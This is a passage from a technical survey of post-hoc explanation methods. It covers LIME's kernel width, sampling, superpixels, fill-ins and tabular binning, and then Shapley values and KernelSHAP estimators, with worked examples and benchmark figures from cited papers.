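A feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of ¼, so wn/4 replaces wn in the shrinkage factor. With λ = 1, n = 1,000 and a typical cosine weight of 0.5, the factor is 0.99 and the penalty hardly matters. With w = 10⁻⁷, the factor is 0.000025, which shrinks the coefficient almost to zero. The ranking of the superpixels then depends on tiny differences that change with the random masks.

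Tan and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels that two top lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For one image, two random seeds gave explanations with an index below 0.4 even with 16,384 copies. Across 100 ImageNet images classified by a ResNet18, the average index for the top 20 superpixels was about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies, so two lists typically shared 11 of their 20 entries.

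The penalty is only part of the cause of the instability. Setting λ to 0 improved stability slightly, while setting all the weights to 1 improved it much more. When nearly every copy has a negligible weight, the regression has too little information to determine its coefficients, with or without a penalty.

These experiments set the distance to Euclidean, as the 2016 paper recommends for images, so they don't test the package's default. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME with its default hyperparameters ten times on each of 100 ImageNet images. The rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed well, with an average Kendall's W of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. Kendall's W is a different measure from the Jaccard index, but an improvement is to be expected with the cosine weights.

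Default LIME can still be unstable when there are too few copies. Zhao and colleagues limited it to 100 copies, about what their hardware could process in 20 seconds, and three runs on one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog gave noticeably different explanations. Fixing the seed of the segmentation algorithm also helps when comparing runs, because the package otherwise uses a new one each time and the superpixels may change.

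### Drawing from the weighted distribution directly

*GLIME* avoids drawing copies that the kernel would give little weight. GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability q and gives every copy a weight of 1. As the number of copies grows, it converges to the same explanation as LIME with the Euclidean kernel, provided the penalty is rescaled to match.

Tan and colleagues prove that GLIME-Binomial comes within a given distance of its limit if the number of copies is proportional to d⁵ exp(4/ν²). Their corresponding figure for LIME is d⁹ 2^(8d) exp(8/ν²), and they describe the gain as exponential. Both figures are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so LIME may need fewer copies. Neither is a practical setting, since exp(4/ν²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at ν = 0.25.

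The experimental results are consistent with this. At ν = 0.25, LIME's top-20 Jaccard index stayed near 0.4, while GLIME-Binomial's reached 0.95 with 128 copies and 0.998 with 1,024. But this comparison is doubtful because, by the formula for q, each superpixel goes missing only about once in nine million draws at that width. For an image with 50 superpixels, all 1,024 copies would be identical to the original in more than 99% of runs. A regression on identical copies can't rank superpixels, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that the explanation is good. GLIME-Binomial's index also fell as the kernel widened and the copies began to differ, to 0.77 at ν = 0.5 and 0.66 at ν = 5, again with 1,024 copies.

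Direct sampling is more useful at moderate widths. At ν = 0.5, a copy of an image with 50 superpixels lacks about one of them on average, and flipping a fair coin for each superpixel would almost never produce such a copy. At ν = 0.25 no sampling is needed, because the small-width limit is just the leave-one-out effects, which take one run of the model on the full input and one more for each feature.

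Tan and colleagues also object that masked copies lie too far from the input. On ImageNet, the distance between a LIME copy and the original was typically about 0.7 times the image's norm, which is its distance from an all-zero image. Setting half of an image to zero would move it equally far, since √0.5 is about 0.71. A kernel can give such copies less weight but can't move them closer. Setting only one of 50 equal superpixels to zero would move the image by just 0.14 of its norm, but masks chosen by fair coin flips rarely remove so few. Their other variants add noise to the input instead of masking it, and SmoothGrad is a special case of their framework.

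### Superpixels

LIME scores whole superpixels, so the explanations it can give for an image depend on the segmentation. The package uses quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. Garreau and Mardaoui tested what happens when a superpixel boundary cuts through the object a model detects. Their model returned 1 if every pixel of a certain shape was bright and 0 otherwise, and they ran LIME on a handwritten digit with removed superpixels set to black. When the shape lay across p superpixels, each of them received a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1).

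The result follows from the formula for average effects. Adding one piece of the shape matters only if the other p − 1 pieces are present, which has probability 1/2^(p−1) when q = ½. Cutting an object into five pieces therefore reduces the attribution from 1 for the whole object to about 0.06 for each piece, although the model has not changed. With a very narrow kernel, each piece would get 1.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, split LIME, SHAP and similar methods into components and recombined them into more than 300 procedures. They tested these on 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks. To evaluate an explanation, they covered the image step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. They used the difference between the average class probabilities in the two runs as the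 score, with higher scores indicating better explanations.

Replacing a square grid with SLIC superpixels, which follow colour boundaries, raised the average score of LIME's regression from 15.0 to 17.4. Blending attributions across segment borders raised it to 18.2. Changing the attribution formula had less effect. On the square grid, LIME, SHAP and two methods based on simple averages all scored between 14.6 and 15.8.

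The choice of copies mattered even more than the segmentation. LIME's regression scored 24.1 with 400 fair-coin masks and 15.6 with 400 masks that favoured nearly full and nearly empty images. With 50 fair-coin masks, its score dropped to 6.8. The images had about 49 segments, so the regression had roughly as many unknowns as data points. The methods based on simple averages scored 16.0 on the same 50 masks. The leave-one-out effects, found by removing one segment at a time, scored 13.3.

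Comparisons between "LIME" and "SHAP" that use each library's own segmentation and sampling are therefore hard to interpret. But the version of LIME in this study had neither a proximity kernel nor a ridge penalty, so the study provides no evidence about ν. Both segmentations also had about 49 parts, so the study doesn't show how many superpixels an image should have.

### What fills the gaps in an image

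By default, the package replaces a masked superpixel with its own mean colour. Superpixels are fairly uniform by design, so this sometimes changes the image very little. LIME then assigns a coefficient near zero to a region that may be essential to the prediction.

Tan and colleagues compared the default fill-in colour with black, white, red, blue and yellow. Even with more than 2,000 masked copies, two fill-ins disagreed about the most important superpixel more than 30% of the time on average (a mean Jaccard index below 0.7). Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, because these runs also used the Euclidean distance.

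Lindl and colleagues describe a photograph of a band-aid where LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of eight simple fill-ins, including black and several kinds of mean and median colour. A flat patch may match the colour it replaces, and its outline can reveal what was there. Their method, LILI, ranked the band-aid first. It fills the gaps with LaMa, a neural network trained to paint plausible content into missing regions.

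Inpainting can also restore what it was supposed to remove. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa painted the rose hips back in because a few of their pixels were left at the edge of the mask. LILI can therefore widen each mask by a few pixels. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

LILI's copies look more natural than default LIME's by the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure that compares image features inside a classifier and is lower for more realistic images. LILI scored 6.7 and default LIME 30.5. LIME-G, an earlier inpainting version that uses an older network, scored 56.5, which is worse than default LIME's flat colour.

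The evidence that LILI gives better explanations is weaker. Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to its highlighted region and scored the crop on how small it was and how confidently the classifier still recognised it, where lower is better. Over 100 images, the mean score was −1.82 for LILI with masks widened by 3 pixels and −1.63 for LIME. This gap of 0.19 is small compared with the variation between images, as the middle half of the scores spans about 1.1. Compact explanations also score better whether or not the model relies on a compact region.

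LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, against 4 for LIME, and was slightly less stable, with a Kendall's W of 0.852. One likely reason for the lower stability is that the content painted into a gap depends on which neighbouring superpixels are also missing, so removing the same superpixel can change the image differently in different copies. Agarwal (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers*, found that LIME-G's heatmaps changed less than LIME's when the hyperparameters changed. But when Lindl and colleagues repeated runs and changed only the random masks, LIME-G was the least stable of the three methods, with a W of 0.723.

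## LIME on tables: bins, data range and kernel width

LIME can grey out a superpixel or delete a word, but a table column such as age or income has no natural blank value, so the LIME package divides each numeric column into bins. A feature counts as kept when the copy's value falls in the same bin as the input's, and as removed otherwise. A 0 in the mask therefore means a random value from elsewhere in the data, whereas for an image it means a fixed fill-in colour.

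### The default procedure

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's procedure for numeric data, and *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's source code, contains the details.

1. Find the quartiles of each column in the training data. They divide the column into four bins, each with about a quarter of the rows.
2. For each column of each copy, draw a bin at random, with a probability equal to its share of the training rows.
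3. Draw a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
4. Run the model on the resulting row.
5. Record a mask with a 1 for each column where the copy shares the input's bin and a 0 for each column where it doesn't.
6. Weight each copy by the distance between its mask and a vector of ones, and fit a ridge regression to the masks.

Categorical columns need no bins. The package draws a value according to its frequency in the training data and records a 1 if it matches the input's category.

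LIME makes 5,000 copies by default, the first of which is the input itself. Apart from that row, the first four steps don't depend on the input. The other copies are spread over the whole range of the training data, so they could be used to explain any other row of the table, and only the weights can make the explanation local. The package also draws each column separately, so a copy may combine an age from the lowest quartile with a length of employment from the highest.

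### The default weights are almost flat

As before, D² counts the removed features, here the columns in which the copy has left the input's bin. The code takes the square root of the usual kernel, so the weight is

exp(−D²/(2ν²)), with ν = 0.75√d

for a table with d columns. A copy that misses the input's bin in every column has D² = d and a weight of exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41, however many columns there are. A copy that misses three quarters of the bins, as a typical one does, has a weight of 0.51. The most distant copy therefore counts for two fifths as much as the input itself.

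As with image masks, weighting the copies has the same effect as changing how often a column lands in the input's bin. The chance is 0.25 without weights and 0.267 with the default weights and ten columns, so the average copy shares 2.7 of the input's ten bins instead of 2.5. Default tabular LIME is therefore close to a global description of the model, with the input's bins as the reference.

Published accounts of the default kernel width disagree. For a table with ten columns, the code and the LIME documentation give 2.37. Garreau and von Luxburg's paper gives the default as 0.75d, where d is the number of columns, which would be 7.5. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), gives √(0.75d), or 2.74. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.75 for any table.

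### What a coefficient measures

With unlimited copies and no penalty, the coefficient of a column is again a difference between two averages: the model's average output when the column is in the input's bin, minus its average output when the column is in another bin. (The default penalty hardly matters here. With 5,000 copies it shrinks a coefficient by about 0.2%.) For a linear model with slope a in that column, this becomes

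a × (mean of the input's bin − average of the other bins' means).

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves this result for the default weights. The formula doesn't contain the kernel width ν because the default kernel gives the other three bins equal weight. Changing ν alters how often the copies fall outside the input's bin, but not how they are spread among the other three.

For a column with standard normal values and a model with slope 1, the four possible coefficients are as follows.

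| Input's quartile | Range | Mean of this bin | Average of other bins' means | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | below −0.67 | −1.27 | 0.42 | −1.69 |
| Second | −0.67 to 0 | −0.32 | 0.11 | −0.43 |
| Third | 0 to 0.67 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Fourth | above 0.67 | 1.27 | −0.42 | 1.69 |

The slope is 1 everywhere, yet half of all inputs get a negative coefficient. The negative sign is correct because the coefficient compares the output when this column is in its present quartile with the output when it is in another quartile. If a credit model's score rises with income, an applicant in the second income quartile gets a negative coefficient for income, because most incomes in the other quartiles would give a higher score. Someone who read the coefficient as a slope would wrongly conclude that earning more would lower the score.

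The size of a coefficient also depends heavily on the bin. A column whose value is in an outer quartile ranks above one whose value is in an inner quartile, unless the second column's slope per standard deviation is at least 3.9 times as steep. Moving a value from just below the median to just above it raises the coefficient by 0.87, although the model's output barely changes. Moving it from 0.01 to 0.66 doesn't change the coefficient, because both values are in the same bin.

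The number of bins also affects the coefficient. For an input of 0.1 and the same slope of 1, quartiles give 0.43 and deciles, which the package also offers, give 0.14. Five equal bins give 0, because the input falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the other four bins also average 0. The column therefore drops out of the explanation at every kernel width and for any slope. As the bins get finer, the coefficient approaches the slope times the input's distance from the column's average, which is 0.1 here, rather than the slope itself.

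### The running example on a table

We apply tabular LIME to f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3) and assume that the three columns of the training data are independent and standard normal. Each coordinate of the input then lies in the top quartile of its column.

| ν | Coefficients of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Surrogate's output at x |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.69, 0, 0 | 1.27 |
| 1.30 (default) | 1.71, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.31 |
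| 0.5 | 2.73, 1.04, 1.04 | 2.64 |
| close to 0 | 4.43, 2.74, 2.74 | 3.32 |

The model's output at x is 6.974, and 6 of that comes from the product of the three features. At the default kernel width, the product has almost no effect on the explanation, because its sign varies across the data range and it averages to nearly zero over the whole table. The ripple contributes less than 0.003 to any coefficient, because each bin contains many of its cycles.

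For a product of three features, unlike for a linear model, the kernel width affects the coefficients because each feature's effect depends on the values of the other two. The width can even change a coefficient's sign. For the model x₁(x₂ − 0.2), with x₁ in its top quartile and x₂ in its third quartile, the coefficient of x₁ is −0.34 for a very wide kernel and 0.21 for a very narrow one.

As the kernel narrows, the surrogate's output at x approaches 3.32, still less than half the true value. This is the model's average output over the whole box of top-quartile values, and no choice of ν can make the neighbourhood smaller than that box. The input (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) lies in the same box, so with enough copies it gets nearly the same explanation as x at any given width, although the model's output there is only 1.00.

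### How an important feature can vanish

Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper changes one step of the procedure by basing the weights on the true distance between the copy and the input instead of the distance between masks. The kernel is again exp(−D²/(2ν²)). The paper assumes that the training data are normally distributed and the model is linear.

This change makes the position of the input within its bin matter. For standard normal data, the weighted copies of a column with input value x again follow a normal distribution, with centre x/(1 + ν²) and variance ν²/(1 + ν²). A narrow kernel puts the centre near x, and a wide one leaves it near the data's mean of 0. Theorem 3.1 gives the coefficient as

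−aθ/(α(1 − α)),

where α is the probability that a weighted copy falls in the input's bin, and θ is the variance multiplied by the difference in the weighted copies' density between the bin's upper and lower edges. The formula is the same difference between averages as before, now taken over this bell curve.

The coefficient is 0 when the bell curve is centred on the middle of the bin, because the density is then equal at the two edges and θ is 0. The copies outside the bin lie symmetrically on either side of it, so their average equals the average inside. For an input of 0.6, the bin runs from 0 to 0.674 and its middle is 0.337. The curve is centred there when 0.6/(1 + ν²) = 0.337, which gives ν = 0.88.

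| ν | Coefficient for slope 1 and input 0.6 |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |

The coefficient is negative when the kernel width is below 0.88. The input is near the top of its bin, so with a narrow kernel most of the nearby copies outside the bin have higher values, and the model's output for them is higher too.

Garreau and von Luxburg show the effect in a simulation with ten features and the model 10x₁ − 10x₂. With 10,000 copies and ν = 1, the coefficients of the first two features averaged about 11.4 and −4.1 over repeated runs, although the model's slopes for them are equally steep. The other eight features, which the model ignores, had coefficients of 0 apart from sampling noise. At ν = 0.53 the second coefficient disappeared while the first remained. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.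 That advice seems right, especially for small coefficients, because a user cannot tell which ones are close to disappearing at the chosen kernel width.

They justify using the true distance by describing it as a smoothed version of the default distance that behaves in the same way, but the two behave differently for a linear model. With the default weights, the coefficient is 0.43 for every kernel width ν, so the feature never vanishes. The vanishing feature is therefore a problem for LIME variants that measure distance on the original values, while the default package's problems are reversed signs and badly placed bins.

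### Turning the bins off

Setting `discretize_continuous=False` turns off the bins. The package then draws each column from a normal distribution with the column's own mean and standard deviation, measures distance in standard deviations, and fits the surrogate to the values themselves. For a linear model, the coefficients are the model's slopes per standard deviation, with the correct sign, whatever the kernel width.

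The copies are still centred on the average row of the table. Weighting them moves their centre to x/(1 + ν²). With the default width and ten columns, ν² is 5.6, so the weighted centre lies only 15% of the way from the data's mean to the input.

The option `sample_around_instance=True` centres the copies on the input instead. LIME's *Releases* page lists it as an addition for "continuous features", but when binning is on, the code reclassifies every column as categorical and never reaches the lines that use the option. A user who sets the option but leaves binning on gets the default explanation, with no warning.

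For the running example with the same training data and the default width, the three configurations give very different results:

| Configuration | Coefficients of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|
| Quartile bins | 1.71, 0.02, 0.02 |
| No bins, centred on the data's mean | 1.83, 0.42, 0.28 |
| No bins, centred on the input | 7, 3, 2 |

The last row equals the gradient without the ripple, but this match depends on the function's simple form. The copies have a standard deviation of 1 before weighting and 0.79 after, which is a very large neighbourhood. For a model that curves more sharply, an average over such a wide region could be far from the slope near the input.

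### Why narrowing the kernel fails here too

One response is to keep the package's sampling and reduce the kernel width ν. Gaudel and colleagues tried this on a random forest trained on the UCI wine dataset, with binning off and at most four features per explanation. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For two test rows, the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces, never exceeded about 60% and did not rise steadily with the width.

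As with masked images, the zeros occurred because almost all of the weight fell on the input itself, which left the regression with effectively one data point.

Less extreme widths also waste most of the copies. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted copies that would estimate an average about as precisely. For ten independent normal columns and an input at their mean, 5,000 copies have an effective sample size of about 4,460 at the default width, 1,190 at ν = 1, 30 at ν = 0.5 and less than 1 at ν = 0.3. A surrogate with ten coefficients and an intercept has 11 unknowns, so 30 effective copies are barely enough to fit it, and its results will change with the random seed.

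In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) use this conflict to choose the kernel width. They find that as the kernel widens, the surrogate fits the model less well but repeated runs agree more closely. The user states how good a fit they require, and the method searches for the most stable width that reaches it. The user can interpret the required fit more easily than a kernel width, which has no obvious meaning. However, the method does not change the sampling, and a high fit at a narrow width may be misleading, because when few copies carry much weight, a linear model can fit them closely by chance. Measuring the fit on new copies not used in the regression would be a fairer check.

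### Drawing the copies near the input

GLIME samples masks locally instead of weighting them afterwards, and the same fix works for tables. According to *LIME and Neighborhood*, Laugel and colleagues (2018) claimed that local sampling is preferable.

S-LIME, which Gaudel and colleagues propose, does this for tables by adding Gaussian noise to the input and weighting every noisy copy equally. It has no kernel, so the noise level σ takes the place of the kernel width. C-LIME samples in the same way.

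Gaudel and colleagues prove that S-LIME's coefficients tend to the local gradient as σ goes to 0, provided that the model is differentiable at the input and the surrogate may use every feature. This gives a small neighbourhood a definite meaning, but S-LIME then also has the gradient's weaknesses. In the running example, a very small σ brings back the ripple's 4.82 in the first coefficient.

S-LIME also returns zeros for the random forest that motivated it once σ is small enough, because a forest's output, like a single decision tree's, is constant between thresholds. These zeros are correct, since small changes to the input have no effect, whereas LIME's zeros came from a lack of usable data. A user can't learn which columns matter from either. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a larger σ or a rule-based explanation. For a forest, the noise should be at least wide enough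 for many of the noisy copies to cross a threshold, which is easy to check by counting their distinct outputs.

For images and time series, S-LIME replaces the on-off mask with a random weight between 1 − σ and 1 for each segment. It uses this weight to blend the segment's original values with a baseline, so a superpixel can fade slightly towards black instead of vanishing. Words can't be blended this way, so the method doesn't apply to text.

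*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) chooses the copies using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that selects the measurements most informative for fitting a regression. This takes fewer runs of the model than drawing the copies at random to reach the same precision, which helps when each run is slow or expensive. It doesn't determine how large the neighbourhood should be.

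*ABLE* (2025), by Khadka, Shree and colleagues, looks for copies at the model's decision boundary. It adds bounded noise to the input, then searches for a small change to each noisy copy that flips the predicted class. A second search starts from the flipped point and finds a small change that flips the class back. The two points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and a linear model fitted to many such pairs approximates the boundary near the input. The neighbourhood is a strip along the boundary instead of a cloud around x, so the coefficients describe which changes would alter the decision. If the input is far from any boundary, that strip may lie well outside the region where the other methods sample, and a column that strongly affects the predicted probability near x may not matter there.

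## Sampling sets of features: Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that the user has to choose with little guidance. SHAP has no such setting. Like LIME, it removes features and records how the output changes, but a definition from game theory determines how much weight each set of removed features gets.

Suppose every feature starts out removed and the features return one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it returns. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all d! possible orders. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S are present and the rest are removed (SHAP calls S a coalition). Grouping the orders by which features come before feature i gives

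φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The running example, f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3) with a baseline of 0, has six orders.

| Order of return | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Credit to x₃ |
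|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.974 | 0 | 6 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.974 | 6 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0.974 | 0 | 6 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.974 | 6 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 6.974 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 6.974 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.97 | 2 | 2 |

The product x₁x₂x₃ adds 6 only when the last of the three features returns. Each feature is last in two of the six orders, so each gets an average of 2 from the product. The credits in each row add up to f(x) − f(0) = 6.974, and so do the averages.

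A feature is equally likely to return at any position, from first to last. With ten features, its attribution is therefore an average that gives a weight of one tenth to its effect when all the others are missing, and another tenth to its leave-one-out effect.

### The properties that single out Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee justify this average by three properties that they want attributions to have.

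- Local accuracy: the attributions add up to the model's output at x minus its output with every feature removed.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input, such as a word that the text doesn't contain, gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that adding a feature raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution doesn't fall.

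Their uniqueness theorem states that, for a given way of filling in removed features, only the Shapley values have all three properties. This isn't quite true as stated, because the credits from a single fixed order also have all three. For example, the first row of the table, (0.974, 0, 6), adds up correctly, and its entries can't fall when a feature's effects grow.

The missing condition is symmetry, which requires two features with the same effect on every set of other features to get the same attribution. The first row violates it, because x₂ and x₃ play identical roles here but get 0 and 6. The theorem relies on a 1985 proof by the mathematician Peyton Young that includes symmetry, but the 2017 paper treats the condition as redundant. Lundberg and Lee (2016) had listed it explicitly in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, and the theorem holds when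 it is included.

The theorem matters only to someone who wants all of these properties. The leave-one-out effects, (6.97, 6, 6), are symmetric and consistent but add up to 18.97, so they fail local accuracy. They are still the right numbers for a user who wants to know the effect of removing one feature. Removing x₂, for example, lowers the output by 6, although its Shapley value is 2.

### KernelSHAP step by step

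The exact formula needs the model's output for all 2^d masks, which is eight for the running example but more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP gets around this with a regression. If a linear function of the mask is fitted to all the outputs with the right weights, its coefficients equal the Shapley values. The right weight for a mask that keeps k of the d features is the Shapley kernel,

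π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k features. KernelSHAP fits the same regression to a sample of masks:

1. Run the model on the full input and on the input with every feature removed. The kernel is infinite for these two masks, so the surrogate has to match both outputs exactly.
2. Draw n other masks, with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel.
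3. Fill in the removed features from a baseline or from background data.
4. Run the model on each copy. With background data, this takes one run per data row, and the outputs are averaged.
5. Fit a linear function of the mask by least squares, under the constraint that its coefficients add up to the difference between the two outputs from step 1.

The masks in step 5 have equal weights because the kernel already determined how often each was drawn. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution in closed form. Let A be the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the share of sampled masks that keep both feature i and feature j. Let b be the vector whose entry i is the average of zᵢ[v(z) − v(∅)] over the sampled masks, where v(∅) is the output with everything removed. The attributions are then

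φ = A⁻¹(b − c**1**),

where **1** is a vector of ones and the number c makes the attributions add up correctly.

For three features, the kernel gives the same weight to all six masks between empty and full. In the running example, fitting the surrogate to all six returns the exact Shapley values, (2.97, 2, 2). The surrogate is exact for the empty and full masks, but it is 2 too high for every mask that keeps one feature and 4 too high for every mask that keeps two. A surrogate can therefore give exact Shapley values while predicting most of the copies badly.

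### A neighbourhood without a width

For ten features, the weights are as follows.

| Features kept | Number of masks | Weight of each mask | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 0.1 | 39% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% |

LIME's proximity kernel gives a copy less weight the more features it lacks. With ten features, the Shapley kernel gives a mask that keeps one feature the same weight as a mask that keeps nine. For any number of features d, masks weighted by this kernel keep half the features on average, and many copies lie close to the baseline and far from the input.

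The Shapley kernel also has no parameter to shrink this neighbourhood. Sampling more masks reduces the error of the estimate but doesn't bring the copies closer to x. A user who wants to know how the model behaves when only a few features are missing needs a different method.

The choice of kernel can change an explanation. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared their estimates with LIME's on a decision tree that used ten features, and the two methods gave some effects opposite signs. They ran LIME's own software, so other differences between the programs may have contributed. The effect is milder in the running example, where LIME gives (2.47, 1.5, 1.5) with a very wide kernel instead of (2.97, 2, 2).

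### Sampling error and when to stop

Attributions from too few masks can be badly wrong and still add up correctly. Suppose KernelSHAP draws only four of the six masks in the running example: the one that keeps x₁, the one that keeps x₂, and their complements, each of which keeps the other two features. The regression then returns (3.97, 3, 0). The total is still 6.974, but x₃ is assigned 0 even though it matters exactly as much as x₂. The constraint guarantees the total, so a correct total doesn't show that n was large enough.

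Covert and Lee suggest a better check, which is to stop sampling when the largest standard deviation of any attribution is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. To estimate the standard deviations, they compute several independent estimates from small batches of masks and scale the variance among them down to the full sample size. In their experiments, the variance of KernelSHAP's estimates was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so, as with SmoothGrad, halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

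The same rule gives a forecast of how many masks a run will need. If the largest standard deviation is 4% of the gap after 1,000 masks, reaching 1% will take about 16,000 in total. Their forecasts tended to be somewhat too high early in a run and became more accurate as masks accumulated.

Covert and Lee also tested a version of KernelSHAP that replaces A with its exact expected value. This version is provably unbiased, but the original's bias was negligible in their tests. Across four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy. The original does better on a linear function, for example, because ordinary regression recovers the function exactly from any masks that determine its coefficients, while the unbiased version still has sampling noise.

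### Pairing each mask with its complement

A much more useful change is to also run the model on the complement of every sampled mask, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes. Covert and Lee found that this reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 9 on average, ranging from 2.5 on a breast cancer dataset to 13.7 on a credit dataset. They could prove a benefit only for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved one for KernelSHAP itself.

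Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works. Any v can be split into an even part, which has the same value for a set and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2.

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Adding feature i to a set S changes the even part by some amount, and adding i to the set of all other features outside S changes it by the opposite amount. The Shapley formula gives these two changes equal weight, so they cancel. The even part still adds noise to the regression when sets are sampled without pairing. Pairing lets the regression separate the even and odd parts, so the even part no longer affects the attributions.

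If a model's interactions involve at most two features each, paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values once it has enough masks to determine the coefficients. The running example has a three-way interaction, which is why two complementary pairs still gave the wrong answer.

### Drawing every mask size equally often

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) change how often each mask is drawn. A mask's leverage score measures how strongly the model's output for that mask can affect the fitted regression. They prove that this score is 1/C(d, k) for a mask that keeps k of the d features, so the masks of each size have the same total score. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1 and then a random mask of that size. With ten features, 22% of its masks keep one or nine features, compared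 with 39% under the Shapley kernel.

The regression then reweights the masks to correct for the new sampling frequencies, so Leverage SHAP estimates the same Shapley values and only the error changes. The method also pairs masks with their complements and avoids drawing the same mask twice, as the KernelSHAP code in the shap package already does.

Musco and Witter compared the methods on boosted decision trees, for which a separate algorithm computes exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the true attribution vector, at ten model runs per feature.

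| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the shap package | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Taking the square roots of these figures gives a typical error on Communities of about 34% of the length of the attribution vector for plain KernelSHAP, 15% for the package and 12% for Leverage SHAP. Over all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the package's squared error.

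They also prove that the regression's error comes close to its minimum with a number of model runs proportional to d log d, plus a term proportional to d that grows with the precision required. The error in the attributions also depends on how well a linear function of the mask can fit the model, so a model with strong interactions needs more masks. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives sufficient sample sizes that grow as d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP and d log² d for Leverage SHAP. Like the bound for SmoothGrad, these rates omit the constants.

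### The best estimators of 2025 and 2026

Newer estimators replace the linear surrogate with a richer one whose Shapley values are still easy to compute. Regression MSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits boosted trees to the outputs on the masks, computes the exact Shapley values of those trees and corrects them using the trees' remaining errors. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses boosted trees only to find the strongest interactions in the odd part of v. It then adds these interactions to a paired regression.

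Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators using about 100 model runs per feature. The table shows the mean squared error of four of them as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's. Permutation sampling directly averages credits over randomly drawn orders.

| Estimator | Text sentiment (14 features, 1,440 runs) | Cancer (30 features, 2,281 runs) | NHANES (79 features, 5,864 runs) | Crime (101 features, 11,126 runs) |
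|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP's advantage depends on having enough runs. With fewer than ten runs per feature, it can't fit the interactions and returns the boosted trees' Shapley values uncorrected.

Most such benchmarks explain tree models, because exact values are available for them, and the results may not carry over to neural networks. One estimator in the same comparison assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It had a lower error than OddSHAP on the cancer data, which used a tree model, but about 40 times OddSHAP's error on an image network. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks and found that Leverage SHAP still beat KernelSHAP, while the tree-based version of Regression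 MSR performed erratically across datasets.

All of these methods fix their sampling scheme before running the model. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that chooses masks as it goes. The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every mask and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs the model being explained on the pair of complementary masks that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

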